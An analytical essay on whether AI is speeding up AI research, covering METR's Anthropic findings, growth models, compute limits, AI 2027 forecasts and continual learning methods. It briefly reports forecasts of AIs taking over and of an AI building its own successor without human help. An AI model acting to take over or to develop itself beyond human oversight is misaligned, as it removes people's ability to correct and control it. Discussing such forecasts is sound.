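OpenAI published a detailed post on research acceleration in November. The LessWrong user Grendel1209, in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), argues that the post should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. Researchers' token use had risen about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen similarly, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 reasons that GPT-6.2 isn't far behind Opus 5.5, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar effect should be visible at OpenAI.

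The flat number of experiments is good evidence that writing code no longer limits research at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that research hasn't sped up, because the count doesn't measure how useful each experiment is. A company with a fixed supply of chips can't run many more experiments of the same size, however fast it writes the code, but its researchers can choose better ones or run fewer, larger ones.

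The two companies' models could be similar because both companies sped up, or because only Anthropic did and OpenAI started well ahead. If OpenAI had stayed at 15 points a year while Anthropic moved to 29, Anthropic would have gained 14 points on OpenAI in a year. nostalgebraist's account supports the second explanation, since OpenAI led for a while after 2024 and Anthropic later sped up and caught up.

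Rising token use can't sustain an acceleration for long. From OpenAI's figures, dprkay calculates that token spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day, probably at public prices. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, three more doublings would bring it to $6,000 a day.

### Task lengths on real work

OpenAI's post was also one source for Naam's comparison, in which horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam also estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison, because the 26.7-hour estimate is for the best model from any company, so the larger ratios also include the difference between that model and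 the ones OpenAI and Google were using.

An error in converting ECI scores to time horizons is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and each doubling corresponds to roughly five index points, so the conversion would have to be off by about 25 points. That is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Some of the gap may also come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, people new to the job took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. If OpenAI and Google use the time their own staff would need, a task that METR would call two hours long might count as 7 to 24 minutes. For OpenAI, the gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold.

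The 80% standard widens the gap further. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β, the steepness in METR's formula, is 1, and a sixteenth when β is one half. Real assignments vary more than benchmark tasks of the same length, so success probably depends less on length and β is probably lower. Two sets of tasks could therefore have the same 50% horizon but 80% horizons that differ by a factor of four.

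Together, these differences could explain nearly all of Naam's gap even if METR's measurements are correct. His practical warning still holds, because a manager who wants work done correctly four times out of five can't tell from METR's chart how long a suitable task would be.

A gap between the levels of the two time horizons also doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns the rate of growth. If the horizon on real tasks were always 33 times shorter than the horizon on benchmark tasks, both would still double equally often. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, and he criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI and for letting METR show so little.

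Slow growth inside OpenAI from June to October would be more damaging, though a change in the assignments could explain it. Researchers who see a model improve are likely to give it harder and vaguer work, which would hold down the measured horizon. Giving old and new models the same real assignments would show whether this happened at OpenAI. The usual objection, that some assignments are impossible, doesn't explain slow growth. With β at 1, if 10% of assignments are impossible at every length, the 80% horizon is halved, but it still doubles whenever the underlying horizon doubles.

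## Whether AI-driven research will keep accelerating itself

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast covers a single year. The rate could stay there, fall back as the easy improvements run out, or keep rising if each improvement brings the next one sooner. Economists have adapted a standard model of research to work out which to expect, but the answer depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

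### The growth equation

A company that finds better algorithms can run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they can look for further improvements. Two things slow this loop: ideas become harder to find, and most need compute to test.

Ideas become harder to find because a laboratory can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The same problem exists in other industries, from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

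The standard equation for this comes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers working side by side duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β.

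If the number of researchers never changes, R is constant and growth slows as A rises.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this ratio to measure the returns to software research in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. The ratio is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once.

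The table shows two cases, both with λ = 1 and an initial doubling time of eight months, which is close to tripling every year.

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | β = 0.5, r = 2 | β = 1.5, r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 5.7 months | 11.3 months |
| Third | 4 months | 16 months |
| Fourth | 2.8 months | 22.6 months |
| Fifth | 2 months | 32 months |
| All five | 22.5 months | 90 months |

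At a constant rate, five doublings would take 40 months. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 27 months. That can't happen, so some assumption must fail before then, but a great deal could change first. Economists call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion if it needs no extra chips or people.

The feedback loop is much weaker while people still do most of the work. Doubling AI's contribution adds only 10% to total research labour if AI supplies a tenth of it, but 90% if AI supplies nine-tenths. A small effect today therefore does not rule out a large one later.

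### Research also needs compute

The accelerating case in the table leaves out the second brake, limited experiment compute. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, each with an exponent of one half, and experiment compute stays fixed. Research effort then grows only with the square root of A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ/2 − β). With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, that exponent is zero, so the doubling time stays at eight months instead of shrinking.

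How bad the shortage gets depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by designing better ones, and the condition for acceleration is still r above 1. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that growth could then explode only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case human researchers alone would have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

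Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labour are good substitutes. On this reading, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

But as the leading models grow, so does the compute needed to test an idea at close to full size. So Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that used the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as the input. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

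Neither number deserves much trust. Both come from 27 observations, one per company per year, with headcounts that mix researchers and other staff. The first version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the answer, which shouldn't happen if that version were correct. The second version has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though they wanted to measure the effect of changing it.

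An elasticity below 1 can also allow a large speedup. If labour and compute start out equally important and compute is fixed, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by at most 2 when the elasticity is 0.5. The limit is 5 at an elasticity of 0.7 and 16 at 0.8. A company could eventually hit a compute bottleneck and still progress much faster than before for years.

METR's findings give a rough check on the low end of this range. If AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.67 times as fast, and bigger training runs supply a third of progress, algorithms must be improving twice as fast as they would without AI. With an elasticity of 0.5, that speedup would take infinitely many researchers. Either the elasticity is higher or METR's estimate is too high.

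### Measuring the return to research

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of staff and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes algorithmic efficiency to have tripled every year. Staff and compute at the laboratories have also roughly tripled every year. That puts r at about 1, on the border between accelerating and fading.

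AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that fits the present better. They ask how much research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, that requires about 15% more research effort. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than about 15%, progress accelerates.

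Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, AI gave programmers little or no measurable help, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower.

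Cotra's much larger, tenfold uplift is also below the threshold. If all of it arrived during the year in which Anthropic's own index rose 29 points, it works out to 8% per point, and total research effort rose by less because effort also includes compute. This comparison is rough because points on the two indices aren't quite the same.

These calculations understate the uncertainty in the threshold, because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. The table varies only the estimate of algorithmic progress and keeps the other assumptions the same.

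| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1 | 15% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold (all training methods) | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated would be enough for the loop to sustain itself under the fastest estimate, but no reported figure comes close under the slowest. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. It is easier to defend the claim that it is getting stronger than the claim that it isn't yet strong enough. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over two years understates the effect at the end of that period.

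### Better researchers or just more of them

The basic equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks (capability) and, at the same time, do them with less compute (efficiency).

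Reducing the compute that AI researchers need is of limited use if they can do only half the tasks, because people have to do the rest. In the model, which uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited compute would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. But an AI that can do nearly every task doesn't help much if each one uses a large part of the company's chips.

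Each kind of improvement has its own return, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli ran the model many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, and an explosion followed in 49% of the runs. The share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs more than knowing all the other inputs would, but published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

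An imminent explosion looks less likely than the 49% result implies, for two reasons. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is measured mostly on software tasks that a program can check, so AI may be taking over the rest of research more slowly. Tadepalli also does not account for any shortage of compute for experiments or training.

Even a return of 1.07 would produce only mild acceleration. In the long run, each doubling of total research effort would raise the growth rate by only about 5%. With a return of 2, as in the accelerating case above, each doubling would double the growth rate. The forecasts that worry people most depend on a return well above 1, and a return just above 1 would feel like steady progress for years.

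### What the evidence from Anthropic adds

METR published its assessment after both of these papers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines what the assessment changes by splitting the loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models.

Davidson revised the first link most, because quality-adjusted labour grew much more than he had expected while Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The third link looks a little stronger too, because METR thinks some of the speed-up in late 2025 came from causes other than AI. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up should revise this link more, unless other inputs such as hiring also sped up. Since progress did get faster, at least one of the links must be stronger than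 people thought.

Compute matters at the second link, where Davidson hardly changed his mind. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and outsiders can't check the redacted analysis.

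Davidson concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "could still go either way". That seems right to me as a reading of the equations.

 The first link is now the best supported of the three, and an explosion needs all of them.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra writes, based on the same assessment, that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) within a year. She reasons that better models will speed researchers up further, which will produce better models sooner.

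A simple calculation shows how a year can be enough. Suppose models now make what used to be a year of progress in six months, and the pace doubles after each such gain. The next year's worth would take three months, and the one after that six weeks. Even if the doublings continued forever, the total time would be 12 months.

The result depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If the pace rises by 20% after each gain instead of doubling, the first two gains take six months and five months. After a year, models have improved by about as much as they would have in 2.2 years at the old pace. With no further acceleration, the figure would be 2 years. One year of data from one company isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

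The sum also leaves out the time needed to train a model. By the fifth step, a year's worth of progress would have to happen in 11 days, but a large training run takes months. Companies can make some gains without another large run, through short rounds of reinforcement learning or better tools for agents, but it would be surprising if those could produce all the progress in the series.

Compute could also limit the gains in a way that the usual equation leaves out. Some algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they outpace training compute. AI researchers might then discover excellent methods that their company can't use until it has more chips. AI labour and experiments also compete for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to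 run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow like that again.

Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1, which makes training about 1.8 times cheaper. Making it free would only halve the total. AI is likely to be best at the parts where a program can check the result, such as making code run faster, and some of these have limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

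Judgment could be the bottleneck, since models are still weak at designing research and choosing its direction. If people keep choosing what to work on, the research loop can go no faster than they do. But models are improving at this work, and an AI that is good enough at narrow optimisation might discover methods that fix its other weaknesses. Research judgment lags behind other skills, but nobody has shown that models can't learn it with current training methods.

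### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding, then research, and reaches superintelligence, all in 2027.

*AI 2027* used 2027 because it was the most likely single year in the forecast, which is earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication.

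The group defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | It would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work |

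For most of the next year and a half, the group thought the scenario was too fast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste (the judgment of which experiments are worth running), and then the intelligence explosion. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point.

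In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Forecasts began to shorten in the spring, when Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon data (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly but added a method they preferred to the time horizon (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They subtract 1 from AI's uplift to programmers, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. An uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three.

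### Why the forecasts moved to 2027

METR's report cast doubt on these forecasts within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the report implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November 2026. The group puts the speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which means the scenario reaches that level in about spring 2027.

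The new comparison doesn't contradict the earlier grades of 65% and 75%, because it covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, while those grades covered many kinds of prediction.

All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down by much. Their chances for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

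| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending researchers' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

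The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on METR's assessment and Anthropic's own data, so errors in those sources would make most of the dates wrong together. The last method is the most vulnerable to such errors because it keeps only the small minority of simulated futures in which AI already helps this much. If METR's figure is too high, the method keeps the wrong ones. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives later dates.

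Lifland and colleagues also couldn't establish why their model had been so wrong. It gave the present less than a 4% chance, so its forecasts for 2027 are doubtful even after filtering. But extrapolating the recent trend in research taste, which doesn't rely on further acceleration, also gives a date before the end of 2027. A sceptic therefore has to argue that the recent rate won't last or that research taste is harder to reach than the trend implies.

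The starting point matters a lot in such models. In spring 2026, Todd thought AI was making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. With Kokotajlo's median settings, the AI Futures Model then predicted takeoff in about two years.

### Forecasters who disagree

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

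Forecasters in an older survey seem to have expected slower acceleration. For METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Anthropic's rate doubled rather than tripled, and it covers only one company, but the doubling came three years before that deadline.

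Cunningham and colleagues note that in May 2026, before METR's report, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would exist that could build its own successor without human help.

Automating AI research is also a narrower milestone than automating all white-collar work. Results in AI research are often easy to check, and AI could take over the field long before it outperforms top experts in every office job. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

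The AI Futures forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 therefore also depend on the assumption that fast progress in AI research will quickly spread to everything else. METR's estimate for Anthropic is weak evidence for this assumption because it applies only to well-specified tasks.

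## Continual learning

Fast progress in AI research would spread to other work sooner if models could learn a job by doing it. Today, a model that has processed a company's invoices for a year retains nothing from that work except what someone has written down for it. Continual learning would let a deployed model keep gaining lasting skills and knowledge from its own experience. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, without continual learning engineers patch one mistake, the same kind of mistake comes back, and the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

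### What a deployed model can remember

A language model's skills are in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies normally stop adjusting them before release. They may later collect feedback and train, test and release a new version, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses that training and use remain separate. S&P Global (2026) likewise found that most deployed generative AI systems don't update their weights while people use them.

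Between releases, a model can get new information only through its context, the text it reads before answering. Products with a "memory" add to that text automatically. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude's software, for example, stores details from chats in a separate database and looks them up when needed. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones.

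### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network trained on a new task usually gets worse at old ones, because the network uses the same weights for many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it complicates the obvious remedy of continuing to train the model on new experience.

A network with only two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The old task is to output 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1, and the new task is to output 3 when they are 1 and 0.

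| Training | Weights | Old answer (should be 2) | New answer (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New example only | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| New example, with a penalty for changing the weights | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both examples | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |

The network could have both skills at once, as the last row shows. Training on the new example alone never reached that solution because the second weight has no effect when its input is 0.

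The last two rows are simple versions of two remedies that *DYNA* (2026) describes. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, which can leave both tasks half-learned. Replay, which mixes old examples with new ones, works better here but requires the old data, which people adapting someone else's model often don't have.

### Long context and written notes

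Keeping the weights fixed avoids this kind of forgetting. The agent instead writes down what it learned, and its software puts the relevant notes into the context of the next job. When a session gets too long, the model replaces it with a summary and continues, which is called compaction.

The method fails when the notes leave out something important. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. The Chinese laboratory Mind Lab argues in Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) that as notes accumulate, they contradict one another and take more processing, since the model has to reread and reinterpret them for every job. It adds that instructions cannot give a model an ability it lacks. Mind Lab would still keep facts in notes and train only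 stable, recurring behaviour into the weights.

### Frequent fine-tuning

A company could instead train on recent work every week or every day:

1. Save the model's attempts and what happened afterwards.
2. Decide which attempts were good.
3. Train a copy of the model on them, mixed with older data.
4. Test the copy for lost skills and unsafe behaviour.
5. Replace the deployed model with the copy.

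The second step is hard for work that a program can't grade, for the same reasons that limit reinforcement learning. The third step causes forgetting, which adds up over many rounds. If each monthly update erases 1% of an old skill, the model loses 11% of that skill in a year.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, reduced forgetting with a one-line change to the training algorithm. They found that the damage is concentrated in the numbers a model uses to score possible next tokens that rarely appear in the new text. Their change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Combined with replay, it removed 79.8% in a test that trained a Qwen model on Korean. Without replay, a 67.9% reduction would shrink the 11% loss in the example above to about 4%. However, the method is meant for new text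 that leaves out much of the model's vocabulary, so a company training on more of the same kind of work may gain less.

A model can also learn a fact without being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that when facts were written into models one after another, varied examples of a fact helped the models answer unseen questions better than repetition did. Some apparently forgotten facts still affected the probabilities a model gave to possible answers, so part of the forgetting may be a failure to retrieve what the weights still contain.

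Testing a model after each update may cost more than the training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and external approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. A daily update would make them out of date every day. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, but it is unclear whether regulators and customers would accept the old tests for a model that now behaves differently.

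### Small added modules

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B and A are two much thinner tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains 16.8 million numbers. The smallest possible addition, of rank 1, has one column of 4,096 numbers and one row of 4,096, or 8,192 in all.

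In October 2025 John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab reported that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in most training after pretraining, and that even rank 1 is enough for reinforcement learning. This fits Ord's point that a pass-or-fail reward carries little information. Mind Lab later ran LoRA reinforcement learning on a model with about a trillion parameters, using roughly 10% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Its Macaron V1, released in July 2026, adds four modules for conversation, agent work, coding and building interfaces to a frozen model of 744 billion parameters. Each module has a billion parameters.

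Modules are easy to remove if something goes wrong, and they usually disturb the model less, but the model can still forget. Han and colleagues found that forgetting rose 23-fold when they used LoRA but left the model's output layer free to change. Their training method prevented this increase.

Combining what separate modules have learned is harder. Mind Lab trained many modules on the same 30-billion-parameter model, varying the order of the data and which parts were hidden. One module scored 36.4% on the AIME maths exam. A vote among 198 modules scored 48.7%, but repeated answers from a single module reached 43.8%. Differences between modules account for about 5 points of the 12-point gain, and the rest came from taking more attempts. The modules also hadn't learned different jobs, so this is weak evidence that experience from many jobs can be merged.

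### Models that change while they are in use

Test-time training adjusts some weights as the model reads, usually by having it predict parts of the text. This compresses a long document into the weights, but Behrouz and colleagues note that the knowledge disappears once the document is gone. They see the method as another form of learning from context.

In a standard language model, the attention layers respond to every new token, while the blocks that store much of the model's long-term knowledge never change after training. Nested Learning, a proposal from Google, adds intermediate speeds by replacing each storage block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If the intervals were 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, the three blocks would update 200 times, 20 times and twice over 100,000 tokens. When the fastest block overwrites something, a slower one may still have it and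 can pass it back.

Behrouz and colleagues built this into an architecture called Hope, which also learns to change its own update rule. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common-sense reasoning, against 53.4% for a standard transformer. In another experiment, they had models study two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang. An ordinary model translated far worse after studying both in sequence than after studying each alone. A version with three extra levels of memory studied both in sequence and translated almost as well as the ordinary model had after studying each alone.

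Hope is weaker than the transformer at exact recall. On a test that hides several facts in a 16,000-token text, it scored 14.8%, compared with 61.4% for the transformer. A variant of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so the new kind of memory can be used alongside the old one. The experiments used long documents and small models, conditions very different from those of a frontier model working for months at one company.

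### How the methods compare, and what companies have deployed

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) offers the most useful comparison because it tested eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. The first test taught the model to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. The second used Wikipedia facts that had changed from month to month and checked whether the model retained the facts that hadn't, with scores from 0 to 1. The third asked the model to predict share prices from company reports, where the signal is weak and changes over time.

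| Method | Where it worked | Where it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions (GEPA) | Highest score on changed facts, up to 0.24 | Score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26; most of its gain in finance vanished after biology |
| Learning while staying close to its earlier answers (SDFT) | Ended at or above its starting level in all three subjects | Score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
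| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Raised the score on changed facts by up to 6.2 points (0.062) without a matching loss on the others | Got worse at predicting share prices |
| Compressing documents into small modules (Cartridges) | Stable share-price predictions, at 55% to 58% | Learned little in new subjects |

Even the best score on changed facts was low, so no method came close to keeping this model up to date. A larger model might make much better use of written notes.

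Results were better in a simulated email program, where each step depended on the last. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success on these tasks from zero to 40.0%, but only to 6.7% on ten-step tasks. The fine-tuned model was trained to copy a stronger agent's successes, so its gains show that training helps but not that a model can teach itself.

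The leading laboratories have deployed more modest methods, such as notes, compaction, long context and regular new versions. Cursor goes somewhat further by training new versions of Composer on users' interactions. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, for customers to fine-tune, and said that it wasn't the strongest model available. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab the same month to build agents that learn continually. Founder Park reported that, as of that month, no team had built a working system in which a model acts, works out what went well and updates its own weights accordingly.

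### Why it could change the rate of progress

Patel thinks the lack of continual learning, more than slow management, explains why large companies had gained so little from AI by mid-2025. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to edit transcripts and pick clips, and rated the results 5 out of 10. A human editor would have started worse but improved. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

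His later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds the example of a biologist who has to tell whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that jobs contain hundreds of small tasks that differ between laboratories and from day to day, and nobody will build a training pipeline for each.

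People gain a lot from this sort of familiarity, as METR found when it compared outside contractors with its own staff. But models with fixed weights have gone from hour-long tasks to week-long ones since early 2025, so the lack of continual learning hasn't prevented rapid progress on checkable work. Patel's argument is stronger for work that depends on taste or on knowing a particular employer.

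An AI that learned on the job would also have an advantage no employee has, because its copies could share what they learned. A worker who does ten jobs a week would see a problem that comes up once in 1,000 jobs about every two years, while 10,000 copies working at the same pace would see it 100 times a week. A single update could then teach the solution to all of them. Patel calls the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and it wouldn't require AI to automate AI research first.

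Sutton and David Silver, formerly the lead researcher on AlphaGo, made a related argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in April 2025. They expect the next advances to come mainly from agents that act in real environments, get feedback and keep learning, and less from data people have already produced. Such experience can contain solutions nobody has written down, and its supply grows as people use AI more.

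The idea has some early support. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had found through its own exploration, and that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test of command-line work. This shows that a model can find useful training data for itself in one domain where results can be checked, but not that a deployed model can do so in a hospital or a law firm.

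The gains from pooling are probably smaller than the number of copies suggests. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a lot and the next thousand less. His argument depends most on skills specific to one employer, but these are the least useful to other copies, and customers may refuse to share them.

If capability rises with the logarithm of experience, as it does with reinforcement-learning compute, continual learning would keep progress faster only while experience kept multiplying. Once use of the models levelled off, the extra gain would shrink towards zero.

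### The case for gradual improvement

*When Memories Get Good* predicts that "prosaic" continual learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a breakthrough. Models are getting better at writing notes and at finding information in long contexts. Laboratories already train models for compaction, which is almost the same skill as keeping a memory, because both involve writing a short text to help a later copy of the model. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz goes further and argues that even models stuck near their 2025 level would transform the economy, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do.

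Frequent releases close some of the remaining gap. From September 2024 to June 2026, models set a new record on the Epoch index about every seven weeks. One *AI 2027* author replied to Patel that companies could move from occasional updates to weekly and then daily ones. The author also gave a 50% chance of humanlike learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's estimate of 2032, arguing that automated research would bring the remaining discoveries forward.

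Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, thinks reinforcement learning is not fundamentally different from the way people learn at work, which is by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each attempt, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use as much compute as more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as much as a person does from the same compute would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it can learn that efficiently.

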